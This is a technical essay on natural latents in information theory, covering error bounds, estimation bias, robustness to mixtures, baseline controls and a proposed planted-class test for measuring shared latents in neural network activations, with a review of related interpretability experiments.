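With 10 latent values and 30 bins for each observable, a plug-in estimate of the mediation error needs about 120,000 samples to bring its bias down to 0.05 bits, but about 6 million to bring it down to 0.001 bits. Improving the constant enough to allow an error of 0.05 bits instead of 0.001 would therefore help a tester as much as having fifty times as much data.

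The proof doesn't construct Γ, so the tester has to look for it. The central theorem narrows the search. Λ mediates and Γ is nearly redundant, so with C = 96 and a stochastic total of 0.001 bits,

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ 0.001 + 0.096 = 0.097 bits.

Γ is therefore nearly a function of Λ, the latent that the tester measured, so a sensible search would start by merging values of Λ. If the tester can compute deterministic errors directly, a candidate whose measured errors total 0.1 bits provides the guarantee without any constant.

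The guarantee can also be empty. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, points out that every pair of observables has a deterministic latent whose total error is at most

min( I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) ),

because a constant latent or a copy of one observable achieves it. If two groups of activations share only 0.05 bits, a guarantee that some latent has a total error below 0.1 bits says nothing, since a constant would do. Suppose instead that each observable is a string of 20 random bits, the first 10 of which are the same in both. A reader of Gillen and Harwood used strings like these to show that the minimum can be far from the best possible value. It is 10 bits here, while the shared half of the string is an exact natural latent. A guarantee of 0.1 bits would rule out both trivial latents.

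For a continuous quantity seen through Gaussian noise, no latent comes near these thresholds. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* derives the exact trade-off for two normal observables with correlation ρ. If the mediation error is δ bits, the stochastic redundancy errors average at least

½·log2( (1 + ρ) / (1 + r) ), where r = √(1 − 2^(−2δ)).

Here r is the correlation at which two normal variables share δ bits. The smallest possible total for a given δ is δ plus twice this expression. For ρ = 0.8, the total is smallest at r = 0.5, where it is 0.47 bits, and as ρ approaches 1 the minimum rises to 0.62 bits. Even with a constant of 2, a guarantee of 0.1 bits needs a total of at most 0.05 bits. Normal observables reach that only if their correlation is below about 0.26, and then a constant latent would meet the threshold too. The strict thresholds in the table can therefore be met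 mainly by discrete features that both observables reveal almost without error.

### Why the bound applies only to the total

The theorem cannot be strengthened to say that the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and only its redundancy errors grow. The pair of bits that disagree 10 percent of the time gives a counterexample. Suppose the stochastic latent equals X1 with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 99 percent of 0.531, or 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors total 1 percent of 0.469, or 0.005 bits.

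A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, which is slightly too high. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times the stochastic latent's. If the stochastic latent shows X1 with probability 0.001, the factor is a thousand, so no fixed factor can cover every case.

The failure disappears if the theorem lets the mediation error rise by 0.01 bits, because a constant latent then qualifies and has no redundancy error. The stochastic latent has an advantage because it uses a coin flip to choose between two deterministic latents, which lets it reach mediation errors between theirs. A tester should therefore compare the total of the three errors with the table. A limit on redundancy error alone, with mediation error held fixed, has no proved counterpart for deterministic latents.

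### Similar predictions, very different latents

The translation theorem also assumes that two minds make exactly the same predictions about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from June 2024, shows what can happen when their predictions differ by a small KL divergence.

Its example is a channel that carries a million bits. The input, X1, is uniformly random. If the channel works, the output, X2, is an exact copy of X1. If it is broken, X2 is random and independent of X1. Alice thinks the channel works, but assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to its being broken. Bob thinks it is broken, but assigns the same probability to its working.

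Under Alice's model, X1 is an almost perfect natural latent. It mediates exactly, and X2 fails to determine it only if the channel is broken, so the redundancy error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or 10⁻⁹ bits. Under Bob's model, a constant latent is redundant and has a mediation error of about 10⁻⁹ bits. Both latents would pass every threshold in the table, but the first carries a million bits about the channel and the second carries none.

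The KL divergence between the two models is about 50 bits in either direction, because it takes 50 bits of evidence to turn odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1 into even odds. In general, if the channel has n bits and the mixing probability is 2⁻ᵐ, the errors are about n·2⁻ᵐ, the divergence is about m bits, and the latents differ by n bits. If n is 2^(m/2), increasing m makes both latents more natural, but the gap between them grows exponentially with the divergence. So no bound that depends only on the errors and the divergence can keep the latents close.

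A reader of the post doubted that this is a defect. A short paper with a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up their subject, even though it contains few bits. Fifty bits is also strong evidence, though it looks small next to a million. It is as much evidence as fifty heads in a row give that a coin always lands heads rather than being fair.

That comparison could mislead someone who fits a density model to activations. Suppose the data follow Alice's distribution and the fitted model is Bob's. The model's cross-entropy would be about 1,000,050 bits per sample, only 0.005 percent above the best possible 1,000,000, but its natural latent would be wrong. A single real sample would be enough to detect the mistake, because X1 and X2 would be identical. But no feasible number of samples would reveal the broken channel that Alice's model allows for in rare cases. The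 chance of seeing it even once in a billion samples is less than one in a million.

The divergence can be far smaller than 50 bits. Suppose the channel works with probability 1/1,024, but its probability under the fitted model is 1/2,048. The KL divergence from the true distribution to the model is then only about 0.0003 bits, but a constant latent has a mediation error of about 977 bits under the true distribution and 488 bits under the model. This doesn't contradict the bound that Foresti and colleagues cite, because that bound averages the model's log ratio over real data. The bound isn't guaranteed if the average is taken over samples generated by the model.

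Real data help only if they contain the rare case. A vector of 4,096 16-bit activations can hold 65,536 bits. If two such vectors became identical in one sample out of 100,000, this alone could add 0.66 bits to the mediation error, yet a dataset of 100,000 samples would have a 37 percent chance of containing no such sample. To rule out a contribution of 0.1 bits with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need about 2 million samples without such a case.

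### Limiting the number of values

A rare case can matter this much only because the observables can share so many bits. If the tester first reduces each observable to 900 values or fewer, the observables can share at most 9.8 bits, so a one-in-100,000 event adds about 0.0001 bits.

A standard inequality makes this precise. Suppose two distributions never differ by more than t in the probability they give to an event, a measure called total variation distance. For small t, the entropy of a variable with K values then differs between them by at most

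t·log2(K − 1) + h₂(t) bits,

and the same limit applies to its entropy given other variables. For t = 0.001 and a latent with eight values, a redundancy error can differ by at most 0.014 bits. The mediation error is the difference between two entropies of X1, so with 900 values for X1 it can differ by at most 0.042 bits. With a million-bit observable the limit is over 2,000 bits. The price of this protection is that the result applies to the reduced observables, which may share less information than the original ones.

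JS and total variation classify Alice's and Bob's models more sensibly than KL divergence does. The models almost never predict the same kind of sample, so their JS divergence is close to its maximum of 1 bit. But using only a bounded measure can hide a large dependence. For the channel that works once in 1,024 samples, the constant latent has a JS mediation error of only 0.0005 bits, compared with 977 bits under KL divergence.

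To translate a JS error back into conditional mutual information, a tester again needs a limit on the number of values. Total variation distance is at most 1.18·√JS. If the JS mediation error is 0.0001 bits, t is at most 0.012, and with 900 values for X1 the inequality gives

I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ 0.21 bits.

Thresholds for JS errors must therefore be much stricter than those for KL errors to support the same claim about translation.

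### Changing the proportions of the data

Another way to guard against tiny mixtures is to check whether a latent stays natural when the proportions of the data change, such as the ratio of prose to computer code in a body of text. The August 2024 post *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* started from a similar question about what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car.

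Suppose that the data are a mixture in which component k has weight α_k, and that the same rule assigns the latent in every component. The redundancy error of the mixture is at least the weighted average of the components' errors. So if the mixture's error is ε, the error within component k is at most

ε / α_k.

A redundancy error of 0.01 bits on the whole dataset allows an error of 1 bit in a component that makes up 1 percent of the data. In Alice's model, the broken channel has weight 2⁻⁵⁰, so an overall error of 10⁻⁹ bits allows an error of about a million bits in that component. The actual error there is that large, because the broken channel's output gives no information about X1.

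The same bound fails for mediation, because dependencies in different components can cancel out. If X1 and X2 are fair bits that always agree in one half of the data and always differ in the other, they are independent overall. A constant latent then has no mediation error on the full dataset but an error of 1 bit in each half. The post therefore adds a robustness condition, which in its simple version requires the errors to stay below ε for all possible weights on the components. One component can have all the weight, so the latent must be natural in each.

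The second version requires only that the gradient of the error with respect to the weights is zero locally. A zero gradient at a single set of weights isn't enough. In the example with two halves, the mediation error is 1 − h₂(α) bits, where α is the weight of the first half. Both the error and its gradient are zero at α = ½, so a small change in the proportions would miss the problem. Measuring the error within each component would reveal it. But the tester has to know the components in advance, and can't reweight a case that never appears in the data.

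### Comparing latents by what their values mean

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also considers building the latent by resampling. For the channel, this latent would consist of a fresh draw of X1 given X2 and a fresh draw of X2 given X1. Under Alice's model the draws are almost always copies, and under Bob's they are almost always unrelated noise. The information carried by the two latents still differs by about a million bits. But if Alice and Bob learn the same value of the latent, their predictions about the channel differ by only about 100 bits on average.

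An addition from July 2024 extends this result to any two distributions. Its bound includes a factor equal to the number of observables, which makes it weak for large systems, and it is far too loose for a test with thresholds of a fraction of a bit. The extension is mainly useful for showing that two minds can disagree strongly about how often a latent takes each value while disagreeing much less about what each value implies.

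The post also suggests defining naturality over a single true distribution that both minds observe only in part. A tester comparing two networks can do something similar by running both on the same inputs, so that the errors of both latents are computed on one dataset.

### The case for keeping KL divergence

After Gillen and Harwood's discovery, Wentworth and Lorell considered abandoning KL divergence as their measure of error. One idea was to compare only the predictions about the observables, after averaging over the latent. The redundancy condition then always holds, because the averaged prediction is correct even when neither observable reveals the latent.

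They also found that part of the resampling claim holds under KL divergence. Let P be the original distribution, and let R be the distribution obtained by imposing one redundancy condition and then the other. The divergence D(P‖R) is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors. In the example with rare outcomes, it stays at 2c bits. The claim fails only when the average is taken over R, which allows outcomes that have zero probability under P.

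*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a more general reason to keep KL divergence, namely that it connects the theory to results in information theory and thermodynamics. KL divergence also suits a test, because errors measured with it add up directly in the bound on translation. The 2026 theorem links stochastic and deterministic latents without changing the measure, which removes the strongest argument for giving up KL divergence.

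## Controls, baselines and the evidence from trained networks

A total error of 0.3 bits may be a good result or a worthless one, depending on how much information the observables share. A candidate latent's errors therefore mean little until they are compared with those of the constant latent and the two copy latents, which exist for every pair of observables. A tester can calculate these baseline errors before proposing a candidate.

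### What the trivial latents achieve

Each of these three latents has only one nonzero error, and Gillen and Harwood's upper bound for deterministic latents is the smallest of those three errors. For a constant latent, it is the mediation error, I(X1;X2), because conditioning on a constant changes nothing. For a copy of X1, it is H(X1|X2), the uncertainty about X1 that remains when X2 is known, and for a copy of X2 it is H(X2|X1).

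I(X1;X2) and H(X1|X2) add up to H(X1), so the smaller of the two is at most half of H(X1). An on-off neuron has at most 1 bit of entropy, so for any two on-off neurons, some trivial latent has a total error of at most 0.5 bits. A tester who used 0.5 bits as the threshold would therefore find a natural latent in every pair.

Let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a copy of it that is flipped with probability q. The copy latent has an error of h₂(q) bits, and the constant latent has an error of 1 − h₂(q) bits. The last column of the table gives the smallest total stochastic error for a latent of the form that Gillen and Harwood's numerical search found to be best.

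| Flip probability q | Constant latent | Copy latent | Best stochastic latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The best deterministic latent for these pairs is always trivial, either the copy or the constant. It switches from the copy to the constant at q ≈ 0.11, where the stochastic latent also has its largest advantage, a factor of 1.82. The stochastic latent usually takes the common value when the two bits agree, and takes either value with equal probability when they differ. Above q = 0.25 it is independent of the bits, so it does no better than a constant. For observables with three values each, the largest reliable ratio in the search was about 1.79.

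At q = 0.11, a latent with randomness of its own can have a total stochastic error of 0.28 bits and look almost twice as good as either trivial latent, although no deterministic latent beats the trivial ones. A tester should therefore compare deterministic errors with those of the trivial latents, and stochastic errors with those of the best stochastic latent that a search can find.

Redundancy alone can be even cheaper. If Λ is any function of X1 and X2 together, then someone who knows X1 is unsure about Λ only because they are unsure about X2, so

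H(Λ|X1) ≤ H(X2|X1).

When two observables nearly determine each other, every latent computed from them has small redundancy errors. At q = 0.01, even the bit that records whether X1 and X2 differ has redundancy errors of only 0.08 bits. Its mediation error is 1 bit, which rules it out as a natural latent.

### When a copy is a real finding

The trivial baseline can be low for two reasons. If I(X1;X2) is small, the constant latent does well because the observables have almost nothing in common, and no result about them is interesting. If H(X1|X2) is small and I(X1;X2) is large, the copy does well because nearly everything in X1 is also in X2, and the copy is then a natural latent in the full sense.

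Whether that is a discovery depends on where the observables come from. For example, two on-off neurons from separately trained networks might disagree only 1 percent of the time when the networks are shown different photographs of the same object. A latent that copies one of the neurons then has an error of 0.08 bits, compared with 0.92 bits for a constant latent. The two networks have learned the same one-bit distinction, even though their wiring didn't force them to. If the second neuron, X2, is instead in the next layer of the same network, the same errors may only reflect that one layer feeds the other.

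A proposed label also doesn't need a smaller error than a good copy. If both have small errors, each nearly determines the other by the central theorem, so the tester can use the copy to learn how the network stores the label. The tester should therefore report three numbers beside a candidate's errors: I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1). A total error of 0.3 bits is nearly four times that of a copy in the row with q = 0.01, but it would be excellent for the 20-bit strings discussed earlier, where every trivial latent has an error of 10 bits.

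### A test with a planted class

A small network trained on artificial images can show whether a measurement works, because the experimenter knows what the images share. The following design uses only finite quantities that the experimenter can calculate exactly.

Each image has a left half and a right half, each with 16 black or white pixels. Both halves share a class, which has four equally likely values, and a style, which has two values. Each half also has a private mark with four values, chosen independently of everything else. Each of the 32 combinations of class, style and mark has its own pixel pattern, which differs from every other pattern in at least 8 pixels. Every pixel then flips with probability 2 percent. Even with this noise, either half alone determines the class to within 0.01 bits.

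The network has two branches, with no connections between them, that read the two halves. Each branch ends in five neurons that output only 0 or 1. A final block takes these ten values and outputs the class and both marks, but it is not required to output the style.

The observables X1 and X2 are the states of the five neurons at the end of each branch. Each has 32 possible values, enough to store the class, the style and the mark. The candidate latent is the class, which has 2 bits of entropy. Because the neurons output only zeros and ones, the test doesn't need bins or added noise. An ordinary network would need one or the other, along with the refinement check.

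The network can solve its task perfectly in several ways, and these have very different errors. The table gives the errors in bits, ignoring the pixel noise.

| What the branches store, besides their own marks | Mediation error of the class | Redundancy errors of the class | Constant latent | Cheapest copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both store the class | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both store the class and the style | 1 | 0 and 0 | 3 | 2 |
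| Only the left stores the class | 0 | 0 and 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each stores a different bit of the class | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 3 |

These networks are indistinguishable by accuracy, so the test measures something that the training score doesn't. To create a positive control, the experimenter can blank out one half at random during training and still require the network to predict the class, which pushes both branches to encode it.

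With 200,000 fresh images, the plug-in estimate of the mediation error is too high by at most about 0.014 bits, and the bias in the estimates of the redundancy errors is below 0.001 bits. A half has only 65,536 possible pixel patterns, so the experimenter can easily check these estimates against the exact errors by running every pattern through a branch and weighting each by its probability.

The class passes if all three of its errors are at most 0.05 bits and every trivial latent has an error of at least 1 bit. By the central theorem, any other latent that mediates exactly between the branches then leaves at most 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the class, or 5 percent of the class's entropy. The class fails if any of its errors is above 0.05 bits. If the trivial latents' errors are below 1 bit, the branches share too little information for a pass to be meaningful. When a confidence interval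 includes the threshold, the experimenter needs more images.

A failed candidate mediator can also help identify the next one to test. In the second row of the table, the class alone fails as a mediator, but the class and style together have no errors.

### What each control exposes

The same measurement should then be repeated on altered versions of the network or the data. The table shows what a sound method would find if the trained network passed because it stores the class in both branches and discards the style.

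| Control | Expected result | Artifact it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights instead of trained ones | Larger errors | A result due to the architecture or the data alone |
| Class labels shuffled among the images | Redundancy errors of 2 bits each, mediation error of 2 bits | Too few samples for the number of states, or a probe that has memorized its examples |
| X2 shuffled among images of the same class | Mediation error close to zero | Bias in the mediation estimate |
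| X2 shuffled among all images | Constant latent costs close to zero | Bias in the trivial baseline |
| New coordinates within each observable | No change | Dependence on bins, noise or the type of probe |
| A second dataset | No change | A regularity of one dataset taken for a property of the network |

Shuffling a label leaves its entropy unchanged, so the shuffled label is a fair comparison even for rare features. Comparing the two also reveals when the plug-in estimate fails because no sample repeats, since the real and shuffled labels then get identical estimates.

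**The untrained network** matters because random weights preserve much of the structure in the input. If the branches in the planted test ended in fifty neurons instead of five, random weights would give nearly every pixel pattern its own state, and the redundancy errors of the class would be close to zero before any training. The same problem occurs with sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random parameters and found that automated interpretability ratings for the autoencoders' features could be surprisingly close to those for a fully trained model. One explanation it considers is that the input data are already sparse and random layers largely preserve that sparsity.

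A tester who takes candidate latents from an autoencoder should randomize the autoencoder too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions with frozen components. In four comparisons where a single feature was used to predict a concept, the best frozen version scored 0.2 to 9.5 percent lower than the fully trained one. In tests that used the features to edit the model's behaviour, its score ranged from 0.5 percent lower to 2.3 percent higher. A feature that passes the natural latent conditions is therefore more convincing if features from a partly random autoencoder fail them.

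A change of coordinates doesn't affect the true errors, because information depends only on which states are distinct, so any resulting change in the measured errors comes from the estimation method. In the planted test, the experimenter could replace the outputs a and b of two neurons with a and a XOR b. Plug-in estimates would stay the same, but a linear probe might do better or worse. With continuous activations, the effect can be large. Suppose X1 consists of two neurons with independent standard normal activations, and the label records which activation is higher. If the tester bins each neuron by its sign, the signs determine the label when they differ, but both labels are equally likely when they match, so the measured redundancy error is 0.5 bits. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees before binning makes one new coordinate proportional to the difference between the activations, so its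 sign gives the label and the measured error drops to zero.

The transformation has to act on each observable separately, since mixing X1 with X2 would change the question being tested. If the network itself adds the noise or rounds the activations, the coordinates in which it does so are part of the network, and the tester should not change them.

**A second dataset** helps separate the network's effect on a measurement from the effect of the images. In the planted network whose branches store both the class and the style, the class has a mediation error of 1 bit on the original images. The error falls to zero on new images whose halves have independent styles, although the weights are unchanged. Both measurements are correct, because the error depends on the images as well as the network.

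A stronger control is to train a second network on different data. *An Ontology of Representations*, a February 2026 post, argues that when different architectures learn similar features, this shows how networks interact with a shared data distribution, and that generalizing to all capable minds is a huge leap. Even a collection of many datasets consists of what people chose to measure, with instruments they designed. In a test of natural latents, agreement between two networks trained on the same photographs is therefore weak evidence of convergence. Agreement between networks trained on data from different sensors would be better evidence, provided that their observables still correspond.

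### What researchers have measured

Searches of papers and forum posts up to December 2026 found no measurement of both errors on a trained network. Several experiments come close to testing one of the two conditions.

An early test by Wentworth comes closest to checking both redundancy and mediation. *The Plan − 2022 Update* reports that attempts to calculate "local" natural abstractions worked quite well in an image generator but basically failed in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world. The local method measured how small changes to the generator's internal vector altered different patches of the image. Non-adjacent patches should depend strongly on the same few directions in that vector, which resembles redundancy, and should have little else in common given those directions, which resembles mediation. Both were roughly true. Two separately trained generators also roughly agreed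 on how an image could change. Wentworth regarded this as a rough heuristic check and gave no error sizes. Derivatives at one image also describe only small changes around it, so converting them into bits requires a distribution over images.

From late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on a more ambitious project, an image editor that would change natural latents inside a standard image generator. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update*, it did not work very well and gave them little useful feedback. Wentworth added in the comments that it had succeeded about as well as the earlier experiment, but that the standard was higher because they wanted to move one person's head, not just change anything in a natural way. The project did not report mediation or redundancy errors, so its failure could come from the theory, the choice of latents or the editing method. In *The Plan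 − 2025 Update*, Wentworth writes that their main focus has moved on from natural latents, and calls it a wide open question how networks represent the structure of their environment.

The most careful related experiment with trained networks concerns independence. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes, or factors, running in parallel. Each of the 432 tokens encoded one output from every factor, but the network's input was only the token's number. To predict the next token, the network has to track the probability of each hidden state. Each factor has three states, so tracking all combinations jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. If the factors are independent given the tokens, tracking each one separately loses no information and takes only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

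The networks tracked the factors separately. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95 percent of the variance in the activations. After training, it took 11, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Linear maps recovered the state of every factor, and the factors occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, unlike in untrained networks.

This is only indirect evidence about mediation. In the data, the factors are independent given the tokens, and the network adopts a layout that is lossless only under that condition. But Shai and colleagues measured variance and angles, not I(X1;X2|Λ), and perpendicular directions can carry dependent information, since a network could write the same bit along two of them. The tokens also could not serve as an informative latent for a test on the activations, because the full context determines every activation and so mediates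 trivially. Shai and colleagues did not test redundancy either, because they read each factor from the whole activation vector and did not check whether it could also be read from each of two separate parts.

*Shannon observables* (2025) trained a convolutional autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, and measured how redundantly each layer's neurons encode the input. After the first epoch, layers in the reconstructing half were more redundant than layers of the same size in the compressing half. Redundancy also rose with the width of the narrow layer. But this measure averages over everything the layer encodes about the image, so a layer could score highly because many small groups of neurons duplicate different details, even if there is no single latent that every group determines. It therefore doesn't give H(Λ|Xi) for any latent, and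 it doesn't test mediation.

The closest design for discrete latents in language models is in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, by Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025). They generated 382,884 training sentences with four planted concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could set the correlation between any two concept values, and they included a randomly initialized autoencoder as a baseline. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, each linear probe detected its target concept accurately and was at chance on the others. Most methods got worse at separating two concepts once the correlation between those concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5.

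A redundancy test requires more than accurate probes for a planted concept. It also requires splitting the activations, for example between the first and second part of a sentence, and training a probe on each part. Mueller and colleagues read the concepts from one set of activations at a time and didn't test whether a concept accounts for what two sets share. Their sentences would suit such a test well, because the experimenter controls what the parts have in common.

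### The data's distribution and the model's

All of these measurements run a network on a dataset, which exposes them to an objection raised about activation-based methods. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods which study activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations, which explain statistical patterns in them, rather than features of the model, which the model's own computations use. One of its readers gives an example in which the data lie along a complicated curve in a plane and a layer merely rotates the plane. An analysis of the activations before and after the layer would find the curve both times. The position along the curve would be perfectly redundant between the two layers, although the rotation has nothing to do with the curve.

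The objection is stronger for natural latents, because the translation theorem of Wentworth and Lorell requires mediation under each mind's own model, not in a dataset. A network may not have learned a dependence that exists in its data, or may represent things as independent when they are not. Shai and colleagues produced such a case by replacing some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the factors separately loses information. The networks still settled into the layout of about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded beyond it only later, and with 20 percent random tokens they stayed close to it throughout training.

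A tester can sample directly from a generative model. For example, the tester can have a language model write many texts, take the first and second half of each as the observables, and calculate a latent's errors over them. The texts follow the model's own distribution if the tester samples from its unmodified probabilities. Common settings that favour likely tokens would change that distribution and could create or remove dependence between the halves.

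A generator trained on the planted images might learn that both halves show the same class but draw their styles independently. The class would then have a mediation error of 1 bit on the training images and zero on the generated ones, so it would be a natural latent under the generator's model but not in its training data. If the two sets of errors agree for a latent, the objection has little force for that latent. Wentworth's local test has the same advantage as this comparison, because it examined how the generator's own images vary.

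Sampling doesn't work for a classifier, including the one in the planted test, because a classifier has no distribution over its inputs. Its errors can only describe how its activations behave on a given dataset. Sampling also makes the model's outputs the observables. An outside reader may be able to infer a latent that is natural over generated text even if no activation stores it. The tester still has to look for the latent in the activations, for example by running the generated texts back through the model and training a probe.

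A tester has to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses a latent. A reader of the Apollo post suggests changing the proposed feature during the computation and checking whether the output changes as expected. In the planted network, the tester would replace the states of both branches with states that encode another class but the same marks, then check whether the network reports the new class. Reading a concept is no substitute for intervening. Mueller and colleagues found that nearly all their autoencoder features correlated with only one concept, but changing one feature generally affected several concepts in the model's output.
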